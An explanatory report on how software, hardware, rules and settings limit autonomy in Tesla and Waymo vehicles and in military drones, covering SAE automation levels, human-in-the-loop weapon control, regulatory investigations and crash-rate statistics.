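# Software limits on autonomy in self-driving cars and military drones, and the human-in-the-loop requirement

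## What separates limited autonomy from full autonomy?

A machine has software-limited autonomy when its settings or code keep it from operating as autonomously as its equipment could support, and an engineer could change them without rebuilding the machine. The question arises for cars whose drivers must keep watching the road, military aircraft that can fly with or without a crew, and weapons that can find a target but cannot fire until a person agrees. A fully autonomous machine needs nobody to supervise it or approve its actions within the conditions its builders designed it for. A fully autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action.

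In some machines, a switch separates limited autonomy from full autonomy. In others, the software cannot yet do the operator's job, the machine lacks a part it needs, or the law forbids the function. An outsider who sees only a person at the controls cannot tell which of these applies.

The Tesla Model Y is used with both limited and full autonomy. When an owner uses the company's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, the car steers, brakes and sets its own speed, but the owner must watch it. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, part of the owner's manual, warns that the software "does not make Model Y autonomous" and that the driver must be ready to act at all times. Tesla also uses the Model Y in its taxi service, Robotaxi. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026) tells police and fire crews to expect nobody in the driver's seat.

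The two cars are similar but not identical. Tesla North's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Model Y Has Secret Features Yours Doesn’t* (2026) reports that newly built taxis in Austin had washers for the rear and side cameras, which earlier production cars lacked. A dirty lens matters less when a driver can see the road. The larger difference is who does the driving, which engineers classify on a scale.

### The levels of driving automation

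*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering association SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. Each level divides the "dynamic driving task" differently between a person and a system. This task includes steering, accelerating, braking, and watching for and responding to objects and events.

At level 0, the person does all the driving. A level 1 system handles either steering or speed, and a level 2 system handles both, while the driver watches the road and intervenes when needed. SAE International notes that a level 2 system can recognise and respond to only some of the events it meets. The car therefore needs an attentive driver to handle the rest.

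At level 3, the system performs the whole driving task within set conditions. The person may stop supervising but must take over in good time when the system asks or when something obviously breaks, such as the suspension. At level 4, the person no longer has to take over. If the system fails or is about to leave the conditions it can handle, it must bring the car to a safe stop by itself, for example on the shoulder. In SAE International's example, a level 4 car must handle the end of a freeway without waking its sleeping passenger. Level 5 removes the set conditions, so the car can go wherever a typically skilled driver could reasonably take it.

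Responsibility for the driving shifts as the person stops supervising at level 3 and stops serving as the backup at level 4. SAE International describes these roles as technical, not legal, so the scale does not settle who pays after a crash. Tesla classifies its taxis as level 4, but TechSpot reported that the software for its customers was still at level 2 in August 2026.

The manufacturer assigns these levels according to what it designed the feature to do, rather than by measurement, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify them. A prototype intended for level 4 counts as level 4 even while a test driver sits behind the wheel to catch its mistakes. A level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still formally the backup. The level describes how driving is meant to be divided between the person and the software, and gives very little information about how well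 the software drives. A level 4 taxi therefore doesn't necessarily drive well, nor would the software in a customer's level 2 Tesla necessarily fail without supervision.

The level also belongs to the feature in use and not to the car. One vehicle might offer level 1 cruise control on the way into town and level 4 valet parking at the end of the trip. (The international twin of the standard, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is due for revision, but these are the current definitions.)

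An automation level means little without the system's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and places in which the system is meant to work. Driverless shuttles have run at level 4 in airports for decades, but on fixed courses behind barriers. Driving at level 3 in mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder, despite the lower number.

Tesla states a wide domain for its taxi, including freeways, city streets and rural roads, by day and night, in light or moderate rain, fog and snow. It excludes floods, heavy rain, snowy or icy roads and hurricane-strength winds. The service operates in a much smaller area. In November 2026, Fort Worth became only the seventh city where Tesla taxis run without staff on board, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026), a Chinese news report. A stated domain is a company's claim about what its car is designed to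 handle, and the company may have technical, legal or commercial reasons for limiting where it operates.

### Where the person sits in an attack

Writers on weapons use a different vocabulary, based on a loop. The National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) gives the classic version, from air combat tactics: observe, orient, decide, act, then observe the result and begin again. For a weapon, it helps to divide the cycle more finely into detecting, identifying, selecting, approving, firing and assessing.

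Suppose an uncrewed aircraft is searching for a radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles. Its sensors pick up a signal, and software matches the signal to a known type of radar and distinguishes it from other emitters nearby. The three arrangements differ in what happens next.

| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Machine | Machine | Machine |
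| Identify | Machine suggests, person checks | Machine, while a person watches | Machine |
| Select | Machine proposes or person chooses | Machine, while a person watches | Machine |
| Approve | Person must approve | Nobody needs to approve; a person can veto | Nobody |
| Fire | Machine, only after approval | Machine, unless the person stops it | Machine |
| Assess | Person, using the machine's sensors | Machine or person | Machine, or a person afterwards |

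Only the approval row defines the categories. The other rows show a typical arrangement, and designers can add or remove a person in most of them without changing the category.

The difference is clearest when the operator does not respond, perhaps because she is distracted or jamming has cut the radio link. An aircraft with a human in the loop does not fire, while one with a human on the loop does, unless its designers programmed it to abort when the link is lost. The value of on-the-loop supervision therefore depends heavily on how many seconds the operator has between target selection and firing, and on whether she can see enough in that time to object.

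Human decisions still lie behind an attack carried out with people out of the loop. People choose the area, the type of target and the length of the search, and they launch the aircraft, all before it encounters a particular target. More generally, the National Research Council points out that even fully autonomous systems depend on people to define and limit their authority.

### Four limits

A machine may wait for a person because it cannot do the task well enough (a capability limit), because it lacks the equipment (a hardware limit), because somebody has switched the function off (a setting limit), or because a rule forbids it from acting alone (a permission limit). The remedies differ greatly in cost and time, so it matters which limit applies.

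Tesla's manual gives an example of a capability limit in telling owners that they may have to intervene on narrow roads with oncoming cars, in construction zones and at complex intersections. Showing that such a limit exists, or no longer does, requires a record of how the system performs in those conditions without human help. Supervised miles are poor evidence by themselves, because an attentive driver prevents crashes that would otherwise happen. Published totals often don't clearly separate supervised from unsupervised miles. When Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles on 2 December 2026, Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether the figure included supervised driving.

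Hardware limits are easier to check, at least for someone with access to the machine, who can test whether the same software runs properly on the older equipment. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders that the company's HW3 driving computer has one-eighth of the memory bandwidth of its successor, AI4, according to the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory, which limits the size of the driving model it can run in real time. Roughly 4 million cars have the older computer. On its October 2026 earnings call, Tesla promised unsupervised driving in customer cars the following year but skipped a shareholder's question about upgrading HW3, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026).

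Tesla's response to a blocked street is an example of a pure setting limit. When a police officer calls to report the street, the company draws a temporary boundary on its map that keeps its taxis out of the area within 1,000 feet of the spot for about an hour, or longer if the officer asks. The cars could drive there before the call and can drive there again afterwards, without any new parts or improvements to the software. A limit is of this kind if a configuration change alone can remove a function and later restore it in working order.

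Permission limits can be identified from the rules. According to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, a company has needed state authorisation since 28 May 2026 to carry passengers or goods commercially in vehicles without a human driver, however well those vehicles drive. SAE International treats such limits as separate from ability, so a car that could handle every road in the United States would still be level 5 if the law kept it out of Canada. The rules can also rule out permission as the reason for a limit. Texas requires no authorisation for individually owned vehicles in personal use, so the lack of a permit cannot be why a Tesla owner in Austin has to watch the road.

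Several limits can apply at once, and lifting one leaves the others in place. For example, a customer's Tesla with the HW3 computer has the weaker chip, runs software that Tesla says needs help at some intersections, and has no driverless mode for its owner to select.

A level 4 car needs software that can detect its own failure, find somewhere safe and stop there. A hobbyist who disables the system that checks whether the driver is paying attention does not add this capability. If nobody has built and tested it for the car, disabling the check only lets the driver stop paying attention while the car still needs someone ready to take over.

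Claims that a limit is "only software" deserve some suspicion because they can describe very different amounts of work. Changing a setting and writing a driving system that does not yet exist are both changes to code, and neither involves rebuilding the machine. But changing a setting may take a minute, while writing the new system may take years or turn out to require a better computer.

### Moving alone and using force alone

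No single scale of autonomy covers both cars and weapons, because the two classifications concern different decisions. SAE International leaves the choice of destination to the user and excludes it from the driving task, so even a level 5 car would go to the address its passenger gave it. A weapon's category depends on who picks the target, which is much more like choosing the destination than driving to it.

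The United States Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." (quoted in Lundgren and Wood, 2026, *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The definition expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them, so a weapon can be both supervised and autonomous. In contrast, a car whose driver must watch and intervene stays at level 2, which SAE International calls driver support and not automated driving. The word "supervised" is therefore misleading when carried from one field to the other, because the level 2 driver does part of the driving, while the weapon's supervisor need not select any targets.

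Whether a weapon can move does not affect its category. Lundgren and Wood point out that even landmines, which do not move, fit the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. An aircraft that takes off, navigates and lands without a pilot can still be a human-in-the-loop weapon, provided it cannot release a missile until a person approves.

In *Beyond Pixie Dust*, Penney, Olsen and Deptula (2022) propose a framework that divides the functions of military aircraft into three categories. "Core" functions include flight control and navigation, "mission" functions include sensor management, weapon release and other tactics, and the third category covers teamwork with other aircraft. Each category has its own five levels of autonomy, so an aircraft can rate high on core functions but low on mission functions.

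In February 2026, an uncrewed YFQ-42A, designed to accompany crewed aircraft, flew for four hours while its software carried out high-level commands from an operator on the ground. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) classes this as human-on-the-loop operation. The label fits how the aircraft performed its tasks, but a designer could still require separate approval for every shot.

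The United Nations aviation agency, ICAO, defined an autonomous aircraft as an unmanned aircraft that does not allow a pilot to intervene. The National Research Council objected that hardly anyone would build an unmanned aircraft to keep its operators from intervening, and that a properly equipped aircraft could operate autonomously with people aboard. It preferred to judge autonomy by whether the aircraft *requires* a pilot to intervene.

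Switchable modes further complicate the comparison with cars. A car's automation level depends on which feature its driver has engaged. Lundgren and Wood argue that a weapon's category should not change so easily. They imagine a missile-armed autonomous drone whose overseers switch it from reconnaissance to strike mode in mid-flight, and they would class it as an autonomous weapon system even before the switch. The same reasoning would apply to a weapon whose operators have turned off its automatic firing mode, because the Pentagon defines autonomous weapons by what they "can" do. A lawyer might reply that a weapon deployed with a lock requiring human approval cannot engage a target by itself.

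## What keeps Tesla's customer cars from driving themselves?

On Tesla's October 2025 earnings call, Musk told investors that millions of Teslas could become fully self-driving "with a software update", according to AlphaStreet's transcript. About 4 million Teslas can't, because they have the older HW3 computer. His claim is more accurate for newer cars, since Tesla already runs very similar cars as driverless taxis. But a year later the update was still at least six months away, and Tesla planned to let owners use it only where its taxis operate.

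### The hardware promise

In October 2016, Tesla announced that every car it was building had the hardware to drive itself, much more safely than a human driver. Customers could pay for the software in advance. The computer in those cars proved too weak. In 2019 Tesla began fitting HW3, a computer of its own design, and later installed it free for people who had already bought the software.

Musk said on an April 2026 earnings call that HW3 "simply does not have the capability" for unsupervised driving, although Tesla had once thought it would (transcribed in Alvarez, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*, 2026). He blamed its memory bandwidth, which he called the choke point for an autoregressive transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots. Such a network produces its output piece by piece, and the chip has to read the network's parameters from memory again for each piece. HW3 therefore needs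 a much smaller network or more time to react.

A smaller network is good enough for supervised driving. In mid-2026 Tesla began sending HW3 owners a cut-down release called v14 lite, which Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes as a distillation of the driving behaviour of the newer cars' software. Drivers must still supervise it. Musk said an HW3 car would need new cameras and a new computer to drive unsupervised, and that Tesla would have to set up small factories in major cities because service centres would do the work too slowly. He also offered people who had bought the software a discounted trade-in for a newer car.

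He gave no price or date for the upgrade. In October 2026, Tesla skipped a shareholder question about when owners would learn whether it was free. Lambert reported that the question ranked fifth, with the backing of 652,900 shares, and that Tesla answered others that ranked lower. Nobody mentioned HW3 during the call. The cost may explain why. If parts and labour came to $1,000 a car, converting all 4 million would cost $4 billion, though only some of those owners ever paid for the software.

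Musk says the current computer, AI4, will be enough to drive far more safely than a person. The evidence for this is better than it ever was for HW3, because AI4 cars already carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Still, Tesla has been wrong about its hardware twice, and it plans to start producing a revised AI4 with double the memory in mid-2027.

### What the supervised system does

In Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a neural network trained on recordings of driving uses cameras around the car to control the steering, accelerator and brakes. Once the driver enters a destination, the car can pull out of a parking space, follow the route, change lanes, respond to traffic lights and park on arrival. On an uneventful trip the driver may do nothing but watch. FSD had 1.74 million active subscriptions by the end of September 2026, up 67% in a year, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*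 (苏, 2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's results.

Some of the software's remaining errors are mundane, such as mistakes about speed limits and parking. Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Tesla now says it needs its own maps for FSD* that Tesla is building its own maps to correct these mistakes, years after Musk dismissed self-driving systems that depend on maps as brittle.

Tesla has to keep the driver watching the road because the software still makes mistakes. Its cars first checked for a hand pulling on the steering wheel, but some drivers fooled the sensor with weights. In 2021 Tesla also began using a camera above the mirror to check where the driver was looking. When a driver looks away for too long, the car shows a warning, then sounds an alarm, and finally ends the driver-assistance session. Drivers who keep ignoring the warnings lose access to the system for about a week.

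Tesla has both tightened and loosened these checks. In December 2023 it recalled about 2 million American cars after federal investigators concluded that it was doing too little to keep drivers attentive while they used Autopilot, its simpler driver-assistance system. The recall was a software update that made warnings more conspicuous. In 2024 Tesla stopped asking FSD drivers to keep a hand on the wheel as long as the camera showed they were watching the road. In December 2025 Musk said the latest version of FSD would let drivers text in some traffic conditions, although nearly every state bans texting at the wheel.

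These limits are settings that Tesla can change overnight, but loosening them doesn't make the car drive better. People who rarely have to intervene tend to watch less closely anyway.

The driver also carries most of the legal risk. Tesla tells owners that they remain responsible for the car, and two California juries sided with the company in 2023 in cases over Autopilot crashes. In August 2025, however, a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla a third of the blame for a 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot reached for a dropped phone and hit a parked vehicle, killing a woman standing beside it. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. If Tesla told its customers to stop supervising, it would lose its main defence in such cases, that the driver should have been watching, so it has a reason to be sure of the software first.

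Germany's transport ministry objected to the product's name on similar grounds. In October 2026 it called "Full Self-Driving" misleading, because the system does not take over the whole driving task and the driver remains fully responsible. Tesla now sells the system in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving", according to *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026). In the United States it is still called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Germany, which is backing Tesla's application for approval across the European Union, also got the company to agree that the car would exceed the speed limit by no more than 10%, compared with 50% in the version that the Netherlands approved.

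### What Tesla adds to run a taxi

The best argument for Musk's claim is the Robotaxi service. In April 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI work, said that the taxis in Austin, Dallas and Houston were using variants of FSD version 14.3, and customers were driving with version 14.3 too. So an owner in Austin might have had to watch the road while a taxi with the same computer and closely related software drove past with nobody in the driver's seat.

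But the taxis drive in easier conditions. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) describes service areas that cover small parts of most of Tesla's cities. The Miami zone, for example, was mostly West Miami and a strip of nearby suburbs. Within these zones, the taxis keep to low-speed routes, largely stay off highways and avoid the parts of town that are harder to drive in. Tesla's stated domain for the same vehicles is much broader and includes freeways and rural roads. Customers expect the supervised system to work on almost any road.

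Before Tesla opens a new area, its staff drive test cars there and record each time they have to intervene. Engineers then simulate what would have happened without the intervention. Musk said on a call in April that this validation was limiting the service's expansion, but later in the call he said the biggest problem was cars that stop and won't move again. Some wouldn't cross railway lines, and others waited at red lights that never changed. In Austin, a dozen or more Tesla taxis once queued in a left-turn lane behind a bus that wasn't moving because a car from Waymo, a rival taxi service, had crashed into it.

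A supervised Tesla in that queue would be a minor nuisance, because its driver would take the wheel and go around. A driverless one needs help from the company. For its own taxis, Tesla has staff who answer calls from the police and close streets on the cars' map. It can also clean the cameras and take a faulty car out of service. A private owner may let the cameras get dirty or put off a repair, and has no control room to call.

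This helps explain why unsupervised driving will be limited when it reaches customers. On the October 2026 call, Elluswamy said version 15 would bring the taxis' software to owners around the second quarter of 2027. Owners would begin by adding their cars to the Robotaxi fleet, which Tesla manages, and the cars would drive unsupervised only where the taxis already operate. This is less than buyers have been waiting for since 2016, which is a car that could take them anywhere while they slept.

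The target has also slipped. In April, Musk guessed that customers would have unsupervised driving by the end of 2026, and he hoped to have driverless cars in about a dozen states by then. In October the taxis were running without drivers in six metropolitan areas, all in Texas or Florida, and Fort Worth became the seventh in November.

In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla still has a safety driver in every car. California requires one because Tesla lacks the state permit for driverless operation. Tesla could apply for the permit, but Lambert says the company doesn't want to give the state the data that comes with automation above level 2.

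Tesla's two-seat Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody can supervise it from the driver's seat. It joined the Austin taxi fleet on 3 September 2026. Tesla said in October that it hoped to deliver some to customers by the end of the year, months before it expects to release the software they would need. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, thought this made little sense. Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, said the company wanted to start small and learn how to manage driverless cars that belong to customers, so Tesla evidently thinks it has more than the software left to work out.

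### Crashes and investigations

In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began examining whether FSD, Tesla's supervised driving software, responds properly when glare, fog or dust makes the road hard to see. The agency had reports of four crashes, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian. By March 2026 it had counted nine crashes. It then upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million vehicles, a step it must take before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

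That inquiry looked at a software update Tesla had already written to deal with poor visibility. The update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*. A later update may do better, but the result suggests that some of these failures are hard to fix in code. Better cameras might be part of the answer, in which case newer cars would have a hardware limit too.

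In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into traffic violations such as running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. It covers 2.88 million cars and began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a copy of a Chinese news agency report. In six of the crashes, the Tesla entered an intersection against a red light and hit another vehicle. NHTSA is also looking at the system's behaviour near railway crossings. In August 2026, a driver said a car running version 14.3.7 had failed to stop at an active crossing and nearly driven into a train, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*. Some of the taxis had refused to cross railway lines at all, so Tesla can't fix the problem simply by making the software more or less cautious.

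By March 2026, NHTSA was also examining how Tesla reports its crashes, and Electrek counted three federal inquiries into FSD under way at once. Outsiders learn little from the reports that Tesla files. In October 2026, the company confirmed that a driver-assistance system was on when one of its cars crossed a highway median in New Jersey and killed a man. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) noted that the public version of the report does not show whether the system was FSD or Autopilot. A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) found the same problem with redacted records in three other cases. Even a full record would not prove that the software caused a crash, since manufacturers must report any serious crash in which the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand.

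NHTSA is examining Tesla's taxis too. When Tesla put the Cybercab into service, it certified that the car met all applicable federal safety standards, many of which were written for vehicles with a steering wheel and mirrors. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will consider how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards did not apply. It sent the company 21 requests for information, with answers due by 30 October. NHTSA is also weighing a petition that alleges the taxis speed in school zones. The evidence is thin so far. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the petitioner supplied three links to videos, and the agency lists four incidents and no crashes.

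None of these open inquiries establishes that FSD is more dangerous than an ordinary driver. With well over a million subscribers driving billions of miles, some subscribers would crash even if the software were excellent. But a system that sometimes runs red lights and fails to stop for trains still needs a person watching it, and those people have presumably prevented many other crashes that regulators have no record of.

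### How many miles would prove it?

Musk said in April 2026 that version 14 was already significantly safer than a human driver, and Tesla claims on its German website that it is seven times safer. Both claims rest on supervised driving, so they describe a person and a computer working together. Tesla would need a great many unsupervised miles to show how safely the computer drives alone, because fatal crashes are so rare.

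Suppose a system has fatal crashes at random, at an average rate of *r* per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians look for the value of *r* at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the end of September 2026, Tesla's taxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision. If none of those miles ended in a fatal crash, the 95% upper bound on the taxis' fatal crash rate is 3 divided by 2 million, or 150 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. American roads see roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. The taxis are almost certainly not 125 times as dangerous as ordinary traffic, but they have driven too few miles to rule that out from fatal crashes alone. A system ten times as deadly as the average human driver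 would still have had a 79% chance of driving 2 million miles without a fatal crash.

Tesla would need about 250 million miles without a death to bring the upper bound down to 1.2. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made this argument in *Driving to Safety* (2016) and arrived at 275 million miles because they used a slightly lower fatality rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were somewhat safer than human drivers, rather than no worse, would take billions of miles.

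A larger fleet would reach the necessary mileage sooner. The 10 million autonomous miles that Tesla announced on 2 December would lower the bound to 30 deaths per 100 million miles, if all of them were unsupervised and none ended in a death. The total would have had to grow by about 20% a week to go from 2 million to 10 million in nine weeks. That is possible, since Tesla reported double-digit weekly growth in October. At 20% a week, the total would pass 250 million around the beginning of April 2027, when the target period for customer cars begins.

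Most of those miles would be driven with version 14 of the software, and Musk describes its successor, version 15, as a complete overhaul of the architecture. A clean record with version 14 would be some evidence about version 15, but the calculation assumes one system with one crash rate, and a major rewrite could introduce errors that the old version never made. Even a large number of low-speed miles in part of Miami would also provide little evidence about how the software performs on a rural highway at night.

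Tesla doesn't have to wait for deaths to judge how safe its taxis are. American drivers have about two police-reported crashes per million miles, so 2 million miles is enough to notice if the taxis crash several times as often as people do. Tesla can also use simulations to learn from the billions of miles that customers have driven under supervision. This is sensible engineering and may well give the company good reasons for confidence, but the results depend on how realistic the simulator is, which outsiders cannot check. When an analyst asked in April how many miles the taxis drove per intervention, accident or fatality, Elluswamy replied that Tesla tracked all of these measures but gave no figures.

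### The limit that binds

Hardware limits the 4 million cars with HW3. No software update will remove this limit, and Tesla has not announced a date for replacing the parts.

What keeps a Tesla with AI4 from driving itself depends on where the car is. In an Austin taxi zone, where a private owner needs no permit, the limit is almost entirely a software setting, although somebody would still have to rescue the car when it got stuck. In Europe, regulators have approved only the supervised version, so the car would need further approval even if the software were ready.

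Across most of the United States, Tesla's customer cars do not drive themselves because they are not yet capable enough to do so without supervision. If Tesla removed the supervision requirement from every AI4 car, most trips would probably end without incident. But the cars would encounter fog, railway crossings and confusing intersections far from any area that Tesla has validated, and nobody would be ready to take over. Tesla could send that update at any time, but it has chosen to finish a new version of the software first and then begin with the streets where its taxis already operate.

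## What still limits taxis that run without a driver?

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis in 15 metropolitan areas with nobody in the driver's seat. But these level 4 cars drive only on roads that Waymo has mapped, and their software refers uncertain situations to staff. In November 2026, the cars lost access to every freeway they had been using, less than two weeks after three of the cars drove into a construction site.

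### What the car decides and what it asks

Waymo's software does all the steering and braking and is solely responsible for avoiding collisions. When it encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a remote assistance agent. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo said that some requests are only to check whether the car is empty or clean, while others are for a path around an obstacle.

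An agent takes seconds on average to answer a request from the software, which keeps control of the car while it waits. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent replies. The software can also reject or postpone an agent's advice. In one example, an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to cross that route.

The agents cannot drive the cars. The nearest thing to an exception is a tool for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the way. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training. (Tesla lets its staff drive a taxi remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort.)

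This arrangement does not fit the usual categories of human in the loop and human on the loop. Nobody watches a Waymo taxi in order to stop it, and the software does not formally need anyone's approval to proceed, but in practice it sometimes waits for people. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many robotaxis stood still in the middle of busy streets. SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* blamed their dependence on the internet. Waymo said the cars had requested confirmation from staff about what to do at dark traffic lights, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late.

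The advice can also be wrong. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an agent. All seven companies Markey questioned had said their software would ignore dangerous advice. That safeguard is weakest when the software needs help, because software that is unsure of the answer may not be able to tell that the advice is wrong.

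### Seventy people and three thousand cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 vehicles. About half of the agents work in the Philippines. A team in the United States handles the more difficult jobs, such as dealing with police after a collision.

These figures show that the agents cannot constantly supervise every car. In February 2026 the fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles an hour. If the taxis averaged 20 mph, about 1,190 of them were driving at any given time, on average. Seventy agents, each attending to one car at a time, could follow at most 6% of the driving.

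But 10.6 seconds per mile is also enough for a 30-second request every three miles, so the size of the staff doesn't show that requests are rare. Waymo could settle the question by publishing how often its cars request help, but it has refused, as have the other six companies. Waymo calls the number a trade secret and says the rate per mile has fallen materially over time. That is plausible, since a company that needed ever more agents would struggle to expand, but outsiders can't check it.

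Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, thinks "autonomous" is the wrong word for cars that get this much human help, and prefers "highly automated". But on SAE International's scale, a car that takes advice from people can still be level 4. Waymo says its cars can find a safe place to stop even if they lose all contact with staff.

### How Waymo lost the freeways

Waymo began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025. Its first serious trouble with roadworks came in April 2026 in Phoenix, where its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving there while it worked on a fix. On 18 May, seven of its cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the next day Waymo suspended freeway driving everywhere, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

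NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to the software failing to recognise the construction zones, "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. The second fault is hard to repair because a car that swerves less readily into a closed lane may also be slower to avoid a hazard in an open one. Waymo changed the software and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

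The changes did not work well enough. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to get around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. It briefly used the shoulder and kept trying until an officer swerved in front of it. There were three more closed-lane incidents on 9 November.

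On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV added the restriction to the company's permits for deployment and driverless testing, as *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported. The order became public on 17 November.

The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that Waymo had offered them only in these cities, the Bay Area and Los Angeles County. The service continued on ordinary streets. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, put the service at more than half a million rides a week.

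Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, and each appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The first concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo has no fix yet, so it is keeping the cars off freeways for now. The second concerns intersections where a person directs traffic. A Waymo had followed an officer's directions, lost sight of the officer behind an obstruction, and then had a collision. Waymo finished updating the software for this second problem on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

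A level 4 car's operational design domain can shrink quickly. In May, Waymo took its whole fleet off the freeways within a day, without bringing any cars into a workshop. In April, after problems with flooded roads, it had tightened the weather limits on its service and updated the maps in every affected car, according to NHTSA.

Undoing such a change is just as quick, but it would bring the original problem back. Waymo's freeway ban is now a setting limit and, in California, also a permission limit. Both exist because of a capability limit, since the software does not handle closed lanes reliably. The DMV wants evidence that the software can do so before it lifts the restriction, and has given no date. Meanwhile, Waymo is testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, a level of human supervision it stopped using in its city taxis years ago.

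The school bus problem has followed a similar course. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the known violations happened after that, and in November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the update had failed. It may take months to learn whether new code works, even though a company can send it to thousands of cars overnight.

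### How safe are the cars on city streets?

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo found that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or 0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77. They had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death.

Waymo took data on its own cars from the crash reports it must send to NHTSA, and data on human drivers from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It gave more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. It also raised the human crash rate to account for unreported crashes, since NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

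That last adjustment raises the estimated crash rate for human drivers. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, has reexamined Waymo's analysis of its own safety. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. The researchers excluded duplicate reports and incidents without a real crash, then judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers, very close to Waymo's own figure.

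Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, although the sample there was small. IIHS could not make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors because companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily.

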